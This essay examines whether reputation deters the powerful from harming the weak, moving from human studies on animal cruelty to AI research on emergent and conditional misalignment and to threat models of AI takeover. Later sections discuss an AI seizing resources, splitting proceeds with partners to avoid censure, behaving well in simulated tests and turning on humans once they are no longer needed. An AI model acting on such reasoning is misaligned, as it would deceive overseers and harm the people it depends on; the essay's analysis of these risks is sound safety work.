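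How vegans explain their veganism may also affect what people think of them. In a conference poster, *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019) reported that participants thought worse of a vegan who spoke of duty than of one who spoke of consequences, and expected more reproach from the one who spoke of duty. An appeal to duty may sound more like a rule that the listener is breaking.

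These experiments mostly measured whether people would find someone pleasant company, not whether they would trust her. A person may avoid sitting next to a vegan at dinner but still trust her with the till. Even so, dislike alone may be enough to keep people quiet. Bolderdijk and Cornelissen suggest that vegetarians and vegans may hide their views for fear of stigma, which would make giving up meat look rarer and stranger than it is. An AI that refused to exploit humans while most other AIs exploited them might face similar resentment if the others took its refusal as criticism.

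### The animal-rights activist caught hunting

Someone who publicly claims to care about animals also takes a risk, because people judge him more harshly if he later harms one. Uhlmann, Tannenbaum and Diermeier tested this in one of the ten studies that the Pipeline Project repeated. Participants read about Bob Hill, whom a news agency had found on his fourth big-game safari in five years, and saw a picture of him with an antelope he had shot. Each participant read that he was president of either an animal-rights group, a hunting association or the medical charity Doctors Without Borders.

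Participants rated how trustworthy he was from −5 to +5. Schweinsberg and colleagues give these averages for the replications, which included about 3,100 people.

| Bob Hill's organization | All participants | Participants who approved of hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Animal-rights group | −2.87 | −2.01 |
| Doctors Without Borders | −1.88 | −1.43 |
| Hunting association | −0.67 | 0.41 |

The activist and the hunter had killed the same antelope, but people trusted the activist less, by almost one standard deviation. They also blamed him more, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap in trust was at least as large among people who saw nothing wrong with hunting, so concern for the antelope can't explain it. The hunter had been open about what he did, while the activist had apparently misled people for years, and someone who lies about hunting may also lie about other things, such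 as money.

The result for the medical charity is harder to explain, because Doctors Without Borders takes no position on hunting. Perhaps people expect anyone who runs a charity to be gentle. But students in the original study trusted the charity's president more than the hunter, so this result is less certain.

Professing concern for animals is therefore risky for someone who doesn't mean it. A man who intends to keep hunting is better off saying nothing than joining an animal-rights group. Because insincere people have more to lose by professing concern, the claim is also more believable when people do make it. However, no participants rated an activist who had not gone hunting, so the study cannot show whether his activism had earned him any extra trust before he hunted.

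### People who put animals before humans

Participants in the experiment by Everett and colleagues thought worse of people who gave animals little moral weight. But they wouldn't necessarily think best of someone who gave animals as much weight as humans, or more, because that person might save his dog from a fire before saving them.

The case of Pen Farthing, a former Royal Marine who ran an animal shelter in Kabul, shows how quickly opinion can turn. In 2014 CNN's audience voted him Hero of the Year for reuniting soldiers with stray dogs they had befriended in Afghanistan. In August 2021, while Britain was rushing to evacuate people from the Taliban, he flew out with more than 150 dogs and cats on a plane that donors had paid for. His Afghan staff had to leave later by another route.

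Many people still supported him, pointing out that the animals travelled in the hold and took nobody's seat. But the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, complained that the campaign had taken up his commanders' time and said he would put people before pets. An Afghan interpreter asked, through an MP, why his five-year-old child was worth less than a dog.

Farthing was helping the same sort of animals in 2014 and 2021, but in 2021 his help seemed to compete with help for people in danger. Most kindness to animals does not involve such an obvious choice, so this reaction is probably uncommon. Still, it suggests that observers reward concern for animals mainly when they take it as a sign of concern for people too.

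### Rewards compared with penalties

None of these studies directly compares the reward for kindness with the penalty for cruelty, and their results are hard to put on one scale. In Guéguen and Ciccotti's experiment, about 19 more women in every 100 gave a stranger their phone number when he had a dog with him. The antelope lowered trust in the activist by 2.2 points relative to a hunter. A direct test would describe the same man finding an injured dog and either taking it to a vet, walking past it or kicking it. Researchers could then compare how much the rescue and the kick each changed people's trust in him, relative to walking past.

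One reason to expect the penalty for cruelty to be larger than the reward for kindness is that, where most people are decent, a kind act mostly confirms what observers already assumed. If an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a man is callous, no act of kindness can lower that estimate by more than five percentage points. But a rare act of cruelty that callous people were 100 times as likely to commit, as in the earlier example, could raise it by almost 80 points.

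The calculation changes if the observer wants someone exceptionally kind. Suppose a couple need a carer for their disabled son, and 5 per cent of applicants are exceptionally kind. If 40 per cent of those applicants have nursed an injured stray, compared with 2 per cent of the others, learning that an applicant has done so raises the probability that she is exceptionally kind from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent. Kindness to animals should therefore improve a person's reputation most among people choosing a carer, babysitter or husband, and much less among those choosing a plumber.

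## Whether an AI's treatment of the weak reveals how it treats others

An observer can learn something about a man from how he treats his dog, because the same traits, such as callousness, seem to affect how people treat both animals and each other. This need not be true of an AI, because its dispositions come from training, which might make it ruthless towards humans but scrupulously fair to other AIs.

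AIs can correctly judge each other by how they treat humans only if an AI's treatment of humans is connected to its treatment of other AIs. Most of the relevant evidence is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train these models to predict a huge amount of human writing, then train them further to be useful assistants. Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in many other ways. But models can be very protective of humans while helping people to harm animals. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model that mistreats humans also mistreats other AIs.

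### How one kind of bad conduct spreads

For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. Each of the 6,000 examples was a request for programming help, followed by code that had a security flaw, with no warning about it.

The model learned to do this, and wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests. But it also began to give harmful answers in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. These included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned (roughly, harmful and contrary to what its developers intended), compared with none of the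 original model's. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the figure was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

The result resembles Kant's claim that cruelty to animals hardens people, with unsuspecting programmers in place of the animals. The experiment is also better controlled than any that could be run on people, because researchers can train one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code. The copy trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so the security flaws must have caused the misalignment.

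Betley and colleagues also trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the first model generalized from the apparent intent to harm someone, not from the harmful code itself. If so, an AI whose training presented some kind of harm to humans as normal and permitted, as society presents slaughter to a butcher, might do that harm without treating anyone else worse.

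Other narrow kinds of training have similar effects. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips has produced misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Some evidence also suggests that different kinds of misconduct rely on the same parts of a model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted a small share of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, before fine-tuning it. Deleting parameters involved in one kind of misconduct often reduced the misalignment that came from training on another kind, whereas deleting parameters at random did not.

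### How far it spreads

Later studies have found that the effect is less general than the first results suggested. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers trained 12 models that anyone can download on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and another three did so once. So an observer who knew only that one of these models had learned to write insecure code should have expected that it would probably behave normally otherwise.

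In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured changes in eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception, discrimination and abuse. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model became as bad as possible. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The two newest models changed least, although the training method may not have worked properly on Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design.

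Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the questions most researchers use. In 68 per cent of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct, most often deception. So someone who knows that a model has become abusive still can't be sure whether it has also become deceptive.

How far harmful behaviour spreads also seems to depend on how similar a question is to the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the distance between the original model's internal representations of a test question and of the training examples. The greater the distance, the less harmful the model's answer was after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. When the researchers rewrote the training examples in a different format, for example by turning medical advice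 into computer code, misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They conclude that this kind of training does not simply give a model an evil personality.

If they are right, an AI's treatment of humans will predict its treatment of other AIs only to the extent that the AI represents the two situations similarly. An AI that chats with humans in English but trades with other AIs in a specialized format might distinguish the two situations at least as well as Nozick's batter distinguishes baseballs from people's heads.

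The experiments provide little direct evidence on this, because they mostly measure harm to humans. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misconduct, none of them specifically about animals or other AIs. Model output claiming that AIs should enslave humans is hostile to humans but not obviously to AIs. Another AI could take it as a sign of general malice, or as a sign that the two are on the same side. Emergent misalignment is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI could betray humans and still deal honestly with its peers.

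These models may connect different kinds of wrongdoing partly because the people who wrote their training text did. In novels and news reports, a man who poisons his business partner has usually told some lies as well. AIs that learn mostly by practising tasks might not make the same connections.

### What good conduct reveals about a model

The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to these questions, so a single one was strong evidence that the model had been trained on insecure code. A good answer was only weak evidence against such training, because the model trained on insecure code still answered acceptably 80 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of AIs have had training like this, one good answer should lower an observer's estimate that a given AI is among them only to about 4 per cent. Ten good answers in a row should lower it to about 0.6 per cent, if each answer is an independent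 test.

But the answers may not be independent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, seemed fine on the standard questions however much insecure code the mix contained. When its instructions mentioned coding, however, it gave misaligned answers, and these were more frequent when the mix contained more insecure code. Testing it only in ordinary conversation would not have revealed this, even with a thousand questions.

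An AI's record can also go out of date quickly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave some models extra text about well-behaved AIs early in training. These models behaved better at first but still became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice. A person's character rarely changes so fast, so a neighbour's kindness last year is better evidence about him than an AI's good conduct before retraining is about the AI.

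### Models that protect humans but not farm animals

Most developers train their models to avoid harming people. If a model had a single disposition to be kind, this training should also make it kinder to animals. Tests suggest this happens only in part.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that expressed speciesism, such as praise for a soft new jacket made of pig leather. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often (49 per cent) than for meat (28 per cent), much as many people in Western countries would.

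In another test, four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. They objected 95 per cent of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. When it was a pig, cow or chicken, they went along with the sentence 59 per cent of the time on average. So the models seem to have learned which harms people accept, as well as a general tendency to object to harm.

The models were less speciesist than people in some ways and more in others. Seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on a seven-point scale of speciesist attitudes, while American adults averaged about 3.6. But when the same models had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue, they nearly always saved one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults showed. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference, and five of the seven favoured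 the chimpanzee if it was cleverer. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may give weight to mental ability rather than species. If so, people who expect AIs to become much cleverer than humans would have reason to worry about how those AIs would treat them.

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested what models did, rather than what they said, when they worked as travel agents who could buy tickets. In one case, a customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The options included a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five options that harmed no animals, such as a flamenco show. Across all 13 cases, an agent that booked at random would have avoided harming animals 65 per cent of the time. The best of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.8, managed 64.7 per cent, and the two worst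 managed 19 per cent.

This is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to match the customer's request most closely. A travel agent who books a bullfight for a client who seems to want one is not necessarily cruel, and the same is probably true of a model. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained only to stop refusing harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, so being willing to help with harm seems to be different from being disposed to cause it.

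When the models' instructions said that they worked for an ethical travel company that cared about people, animals and places, they avoided harmful bookings more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 94 per cent of the time. An observer who saw one of these models book a bullfight would therefore learn at least as much about the company that wrote its instructions as about the model.

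Publicity may also affect which activities the models avoid. They avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. Across the 13 cases, they were more likely to avoid an activity if its effects on animals had received more attention in news articles, web searches and Wikipedia (a correlation of 0.58). We would expect this if models mainly repeat objections that people have already made.

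### Training a model to care about animals

A more direct test of whether concern for animals and concern for humans are connected is to increase one and see whether the other changes. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model made by Meta. They trained one copy on a few thousand invented documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decision-making, and another copy on documents about urban density.

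The copy trained on the animal documents scored higher on a test of compassion towards animals (55.7 per cent against 44.8 per cent). It also scored higher on a 15-question test that mostly concerned humans, although the documents were only about animals. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.007), and it remained after some ordinary training as an assistant.

This result is the closest AI parallel to Kant's idea that sympathy with animals helps people treat each other well. But the documents used broad phrases such as "sentient beings", which also cover humans, so the model may have learned a general rule about welfare. In that case, the result would not show that its concern for animals and its concern for humans were already connected. The study also tested only one small model, with a short test that another AI graded.

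A useful reverse experiment would be to train a model on documents about compassion for humans and then test how it treats pigs. The speciesism results suggest that the effect might be weak in this direction, since years of training models to be considerate to humans have left many of them fairly indifferent to farm animals.

Training a model to be helpful may make its answers less considerate of animals. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model already trained on compassionate documents, which scored 60.2 per cent on the animal test. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of generally helpful answers and another on 5,000 programming examples. The helpful copy's score fell to 35.7 per cent, while the programming copy scored 65.2 per cent.

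The helpful copy also did worse on a broader test of moral reasoning in English, scoring 46.4 per cent against the programming copy's 71.9 per cent. This suggests that concern for animals and general moral reasoning can decline together. But the two copies scored about the same on the broader test when it included questions in Malay and Hindi, while the gap on the animal test remained in other languages, so the two are at least partly separate.

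The drop on the animal test may matter more to an observer than the languages. A model can become more pleasant to the people it serves while becoming less considerate of animals, which it does not serve. Excellent service from such a model would give another AI little reason to conclude that the model was kind.

### Which minds a model groups together

How an AI treats others may depend partly on whether it represents them as having minds. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, studied how safety training affects these representations. They asked three small models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much various things have mental qualities such as consciousness. Then they removed a pattern of internal activity that makes the models refuse harmful requests, to approximate the models without safety training. In a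 separate experiment, they added a pattern that makes a model say it is conscious.

| What the models rated | Normal models | Refusal pattern removed | Consciousness pattern added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Non-human animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

500 Americans gave animals an average rating of 6.25, and the normal models rated animals much lower. Removing the refusal pattern raised the models' ratings of themselves, other chatbots and animals, but the small rise for humans could easily be due to chance. Safety training that discourages a model from claiming to have a mind may therefore also lead it to deny that animals have minds.

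If these ratings affected how models treat others, a model's treatment of humans would be a poor guide to its treatment of AIs, because the ratings for AIs changed a lot while those for humans hardly changed. Its treatment of animals would be a better guide, because the ratings for animals changed in the same direction as those for AIs.

That condition is very uncertain. Kim and colleagues measured what models say about minds, but did not test how the models treat anyone. The models they studied are also much weaker than current ones. Ratings for technology and for natural things such as the ocean rose too, so the changes may have made the models more likely to attribute minds to almost everything, rather than revealing a special link between AIs and animals.

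### Whether models judge others by how they treat the weak

Even if an AI's treatment of humans revealed its character, this would affect its reputation only if other AIs judged its character by that treatment. Researchers have begun to study reputation among AIs. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), for example, is about indirect reciprocity among self-interested language models that gossip about each other. But it builds on standard models like Nowak and Sigmund's, which leave out hens and would perhaps leave out humans among much more powerful AIs.

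No published experiment seems to have had language models judge a person, or another AI, by how they treat animals or weaker AIs. Researchers could easily run a simple version, using models in place of the students to repeat the study of the man who beats his girlfriend's cat, and see whether the models also judge him more harshly than the man who beats his girlfriend.

A result like this would be hard to interpret, though. Models have been trained on a great deal of text about men who beat animals, possibly including the original study, so their answers might only reflect what people think. Their answers might also be a poor guide to how they would act. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgements of particular cases. The gap between judgement and conduct could be even wider,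 especially when acting on a judgement has a downside.

A better experiment would make models give something up to avoid a partner that had cheated. A model could choose between two AI partners for a series of trades, after seeing how each had behaved. One partner would offer slightly better terms but would have cheated a human customer, a much weaker AI or an equally capable AI, depending on the version. If models avoided partners that had cheated equally capable AIs but traded with those that had cheated humans, that would suggest that harming humans does little damage to an AI's reputation.

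Researchers would also need to check whether it was sensible for AIs to avoid partners that cheat humans. They could fine-tune some models to cheat human customers, leave other models unchanged, and let both kinds trade with other AIs. If the models trained to cheat humans were just as honest with AIs as the unchanged models, an AI that cared only about its own profits would have no reason to avoid them.

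## Where the analogy between animals and humans under AI fails

For decades, writers on AI have compared humans under AI to animals under humans. Most meant the comparison as a warning about power, and hardly any asked whether powerful AIs would judge each other by how they treated the weak. On that question, some differences between the two cases make the outlook for humans worse than the record with animals suggests, and others make it better.

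### Who has used the comparison

On an internet mailing list in 2000, Eugene Leitl argued that intelligent players who meet repeatedly tend to cooperate, because they can recognize each other and remember past dealings. He made an exception for grossly unequal players and saw no "rational reason for being nice to those who can't reciprocate", though he said he was nice to them anyway. Samantha Atkins (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, called this a distressing prognosis, since a smarter AI or alien might then treat humans roughly the way humans treat animals.

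Leitl seems to have been thinking of direct reciprocity. A hen can't repay a farmer for a bigger cage, and humans might have nothing to offer a superhuman AI. But if other people reward the farmer for the bigger cage, it doesn't matter that the hen can't. Atkins's gloomy conclusion follows only if observers don't care how the powerful treat the weak.

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues that humans have power over other species because of their intelligence, so if they build more intelligent machines, they will have to keep power forever over entities much stronger than themselves. You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell* summarizes his best-known version of this comparison, the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas and humans separated about ten million years ago, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans choose to do, since humans could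 ruin them even without hating them. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, which would keep humans out of the gorillas' position.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls a similar argument the "second species" argument. It says that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, which is scary. He thinks the argument is far from conclusive, partly because humans get to build the AIs. He also says humans should meet strange minds gently. His examples include a film-maker who patiently befriended an octopus, and Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see bears as fellow creatures, even though they did not see him as one.

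In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Nate Soares argued over whether AIs might be slightly kind. Christiano pointed out that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and guessed that they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on providing it. He thought it odd to be confident that AIs would care a million times less, since humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. Even a trillionth of a vast AI civilization's resources might be enough for humans to live on. Still, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

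Soares doubted that humans have the kind of care that would help. If people met a young alien civilization, he expected them to try to improve the aliens, for example by teaching them the meaning of friendship, instead of giving them what they wanted. During the exchange he became somewhat more inclined to think that AIs would keep humans alive but change them.

Humans easily spend Christiano's millionth of their resources on helping animals. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, a millionth of which is a little over $100 million, and the ASPCA alone raises more than that. But, as one reader of the exchange objected, humans spend far more on harming animals than on helping them. Christiano claimed only that people kill cows because it helps them achieve something, and that they would not do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. A little kindness may therefore protect the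 weak when sparing them requires giving up almost nothing, but do little for them otherwise.

If AIs cared slightly about humans, their kindness wouldn't depend on being observed. They might also think slightly worse of an AI that harmed humans, which would affect that AI's reputation.

According to *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (Milburn, 2017), Nozick left open in 1974 that extraterrestrials might be greater than persons and might warrant different treatment. He imagined three levels of moral status. A being at the highest level may not be sacrificed for anyone else. A being at the middle level may be sacrificed for those above it but not for its equals, and one at the lowest level may be sacrificed for its equals too. People tend to put animals at the lowest level and themselves at the highest, but Nozick asked whether humans might really be at the middle level.

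An AI that believed in such a scale could be completely fair to other AIs and still sacrifice humans on principle. Other AIs that accepted the scale would have no reason to think worse of that AI, just as most people don't think worse of someone for farming pigs.

### The roles, and what would deter harm

Both cases involve a stronger party that might do harm, a weaker party that might suffer it, and observers whose cooperation the stronger party wants.

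| Role | Animals under humans | Humans under AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger party | A person or company | A powerful AI |
| Weaker party | An animal | One human, or all of them |
| Observers | Other people | Other powerful AIs and, for a time, other humans |
| What observers can withhold | Work, custom, friendship | Trade, computing power, help in a conflict |

Reputation deters a purely self-interested AI from harming humans if it would gain less than *p* × *s* × *V* from the harm. Here *p* is the chance that the harm becomes known, *s* is the share of the AI's partners who would then stop cooperating with it, and *V* is the value to the AI of all its partners' cooperation.

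If *p* is 0.9, *s* is 0.5 and *V* is 100, the AI's expected loss is 45. That deters it from tormenting a human for amusement worth 1, but not from seizing land and factories worth 200.

Better detection and stronger disapproval would not prevent the seizure, because even if the AI were sure to be found out and every partner withdrew, it would lose 100 and gain 200. With *p* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.5, its partners' cooperation would have to be worth more than 444 for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

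The share who would withdraw, *s*, is also likely to be much smaller for some harms than for others. It is close to zero for accepted harm to animals, mainly because the observers take part too, and a smaller *s* lowers the expected loss.

| Share of partners who would withdraw | Expected loss | Is cruelty worth 1 deterred? | Is seizure worth 200 deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | Yes | No |
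| 50% | 45 | Yes | No |
| 10% | 9 | Yes | No |
| 1% | 0.9 | No | No |

The share would probably stay high for pointless cruelty, which few AIs would have any reason to defend, and fall for whatever most of them found profitable. An AI planning a seizure could lower the share by splitting the proceeds with partners. If it gave them 80 of the 200 it gained, many of them would have a reason to overlook the seizure, and the AI would still be 120 better off. Farmers do something similar, without meaning to, when they sell their neighbours cheap meat.

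For harms of moderate value, the same AIs could settle into either refraining or offending, depending on how many would withdraw from an offender at the start. Suppose a harm is worth 30 to any AI that commits it. With *p* at 0.9 and *V* at 100, reputation deters the harm if more than a third of partners would withdraw. If two-thirds would, an offender expects to lose 60, so AIs refrain and the norm survives. If only a fifth would, an offender expects to lose 18, so AIs commit the harm. The remaining objectors would then have to shun almost everyone, and would probably give up.

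A successful seizure may also make *V* smaller. An AI that has taken over enough mines, power stations and chip factories needs others less, so by the time its partners withdraw, their cooperation may be worth 20 to it instead of 100. If one AI became stronger than all the others combined, it might not need partners at all. Even dictators need guards, so no human is in this position.

### What the AI observers care about

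People who hear that a man has beaten a dog are often upset for the dog. AIs that learn another AI has harmed a human may not be upset for the human, and they would then think worse of that AI only if they were persuaded that the harm was a threat to themselves. Concern for reputation may therefore protect humans less than it protects animals.

The usual reply is that AIs learn from human writing and may pick up human sympathies, but those sympathies are selective. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry observes that people sympathize mainly with pets and similar animals, and much less with those they class as food, game or pests. Some current models show a similar pattern.

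An AI that copied human prejudices might suit humans quite well, because almost everything people write treats humans as mattering most. But an AI could learn a different lesson from the same writing. Milburn describes a review in which Nozick suggested that members of any species may legitimately give each other extra weight. Milburn thinks Nozick's arguments for this were poor, and says Nozick knew it. An AI that absorbed the principle anyway would give extra weight to other AIs.

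AIs may also lose whatever sympathy they start with. If AIs compete for resources, those that use none on humans may outgrow those that use a little. Christiano accepted a version of this worry, agreeing that an AI trained long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually stop being kind.

AI observers may also feel less threatened by violence. A woman whose neighbour beats his dog has some reason to fear that he will hit her too. An AI with copies of itself in several countries has little to fear from being hit, or perhaps even from the destruction of any one building. It would still worry about fraud and sabotage, but it might not see an AI that bulldozes a human town as a threat to itself.

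On the other hand, AIs may have to worry about being overtaken by stronger successors, which people who mistreat pigs have never had to do. The statistician I. J. Good reportedly proposed that everyone should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. An AI that expected stronger successors might find this rule appealing. But treating weaker beings well would protect the AI only if its successors cared about its record, and they would face the same temptations to mistreat the weak.

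Unlike humans, many AIs may also be copies of one another. If an AI robbed humans, its copies would have little reason to be shocked, since they would probably have done the same in its place. If most of the observers were copies of the offender, *s* might be very low. But unrelated AIs could treat the robbery as evidence about every copy, much as people may distrust a whole breed of dog after one bite. All the copies would then lose business, which might motivate them to prevent such incidents. This could help humans as long as several independent kinds of AI needed each other.

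### Inspection in place of character

People pay attention to how a man treats his dog because they can't observe his thoughts directly. AIs may be able to examine an AI partner's code, training and complete record of past deals. They might also run a copy of it through thousands of simulated trades to see when it cheats.

If inspection worked well, a partner's treatment of humans would add little to what the inspection had shown. Suppose an AI believes that 10 per cent of possible partners would betray a weaker AI, and that these partners are four times as likely as others to have robbed humans. If it learns that a partner has robbed humans, it should raise its estimate of the chance of betrayal from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, which might well be enough to end the relationship. But if an inspection had already lowered that estimate to 0.1 per cent, the same news would raise it only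 to about 0.4 per cent.

This assumes that inspection is reliable. Models can behave well on standard tests and badly in particular circumstances, and a clever AI might recognize a simulated trade and behave well until the real one. A partner most wants to know what the AI will do once it no longer needs the partner, which is also the hardest thing to test. If an AI was honest with humans while they were useful and robbed them when they weren't, potential partners would have a real example of how it treats those it no longer needs.

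Inspectors would still have to decide whether the case was relevant. They might find that the AI classed humans and AIs as entirely different kinds of being, and that its honesty towards AIs was robust. Inspection therefore seems likely to help humans if AIs have general dispositions towards the weak, and to hurt them if AIs can keep their treatment of humans separate from their treatment of other AIs. Inspection would also make harm harder to hide, but this is a minor benefit in the example above, because raising the chance of discovery from 0.9 to 1 raises the expected loss only from 45 to 50.

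### Harm for profit

The harm people most fear from AI is more like farming or clearing a forest than beating a cat. Barry points out that a worker in a broiler house need not be a sadist, and the same is true of an AI that took farmland for data centres.

Such harm may not even look like an offence. Americans had more than 25 million horses and mules in about 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars had replaced them. Nobody thought worse of a farmer for buying a tractor, though many horses went to slaughter and many more were never born.

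In another essay in his series, Carlsmith imagines something similar happening to humans without any crime. A group of kind, honest and unusually productive people who love making paperclips gradually come to own most of the world's capital through fair deals. Everyone else keeps a generous private plot, but most of the future's resources become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different sort of wrong from killing people and taking their things.

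AIs might have a strong norm against theft, because they want to keep their own property, but no objection to buying humans out. Reputation could then protect what humans own but not their wages, influence or ability to buy more. Similarly, a landlord who evicts a family for not paying rent usually keeps his standing with other landlords.

A moral argument could make matters worse. In *Constraints and Animals*, Nozick worries that if people may sacrifice animals for a greater total benefit, people might be "utility devourers" who always gain more from each sacrifice than the animal loses. Animals would then nearly always be sacrificed, which he thought made them too subordinate. AIs that experienced far more than humans do, or merely claimed to, could use the same reasoning against humans.

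The best reply is that AI may eventually gain little from displacing humans. Space contains much more energy and matter than Earth does, so a large AI civilization might give up very little by leaving humans alone. If it gained only 5 from taking over their cities, an expected loss of 45 would be more than enough to deter it. But this is least true at the beginning, when the power stations, mines and factories are all on Earth and mostly near people, so humans would need protection during that period.

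### Whether it helps that humans can speak

Unlike animals, humans can tell observers what happened to them, make agreements and write laws. A hen in a battery cage relies on someone else to film its conditions. This difference clearly favours humans, though how much it helps depends on whether anyone is obliged to listen.

Barry gives the strongest evidence for doubt. The philosopher David Hume held that rules of justice arise among people who are roughly equal in power and can benefit from each other's restraint. Barry takes this as an account of when moral rules actually restrain anyone, and thinks it explains how humans treat other animals. It also explains, on this view, why victors enslaved the people they had defeated and why European settlers almost exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, even though those peoples could speak, bargain and plead as well as anyone.

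Being able to testify doesn't help if observers won't accept the testimony. In 1854 California's Supreme Court overturned a white man's conviction for murdering a Chinese miner, because it ruled that Chinese witnesses could not testify against a white defendant. AIs might likewise dismiss human reports as confused or too slow, or have no procedure for hearing them.

Speech isn't necessary for protection either. Babies can't make agreements, but most societies protect them because adults care about them and speak on their behalf. Barry asks why nobody could represent a monkey or a dog in a negotiation about justice if philosophers can imagine someone representing a day-old infant. Protection seems to depend mainly on having a powerful advocate, and one question about AIs is whether any of them would advocate for humans.

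Speech could help humans most with AIs that already care about them a little. Soares feared that such AIs would help in ways that humans would hate. Christiano replied that normal people trying to help some creatures would try something else if they found that the creatures disliked it. Humans could explain in detail what an AI was getting wrong, whereas cats can only scratch or hide when their owners make a mistake. An AI would also understand them, unlike Treadwell's bear, but it could still harm them, just as a good con artist harms victims he understands very well.

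### Whether it helps that humans built the AIs

Humans design AIs and choose what they learn, which no animal did for humans. This may be humans' largest advantage. Because humans also train the observers, developers could try to train every powerful AI to avoid any AI that harms humans, which would raise *s* directly.

How well this would work depends on whether the training survives later changes and applies in situations that developers didn't foresee. Some of the evidence on that is discouraging. If it did work, developers could presumably also train the AIs not to harm humans. Training the observers would then be a second line of defence, useful mostly when one developer's training succeeds and another's fails.

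Other AIs might also see an AI that harmed its makers as a traitor, and reason that if it was willing to turn on the people who built, ran and depended on it, it would turn on anybody. Kant raises a similar worry about a master who shoots his old dog after years of service, although in the AI case the stronger party would be the one that had served. The betrayal would be especially informative if the AI had broken promises to humans once it was safe to do so.

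If AIs thought humans had bred them for service, they might regard taking power as an escape. Nozick considers parents who have a child only to eat it, and who point out that it would otherwise never have existed. He answers that an existing person has claims even against those who created him in order to violate those claims. He also asks whether it would be all right to breed slaves who were content with their lot, and whether people did this when they domesticated animals. Most observers of an AI taking power would be AIs with the same makers, and perhaps the same grievance, so they might admire that AI.

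This gives humans a practical reason to treat AIs decently while they can, whether or not AIs have moral status. Decent treatment would at least make the grievance harder to believe.

### The period when humans still have power

Unlike animals, which never controlled their masters' food or electricity, humans still control the chips, power stations and money that AIs depend on, and can retrain a model or switch it off. Carlsmith points out that tolerance and respect for boundaries are most useful in practice between parties of roughly comparable power, because they can otherwise do each other a lot of damage. He thinks humans and AIs may be closer to equal, at least in expectation, at crucial stages on the way to the future that many people who worry about AI imagine, where one side has all the power.

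During such a stage, humans would be observers as well as potential victims. An AI that cheated a hospital in Leeds would risk losing customers in Osaka. For a while, the situation would be more like ordinary trade among people than like farming, and reputation might restrain AIs reasonably well.

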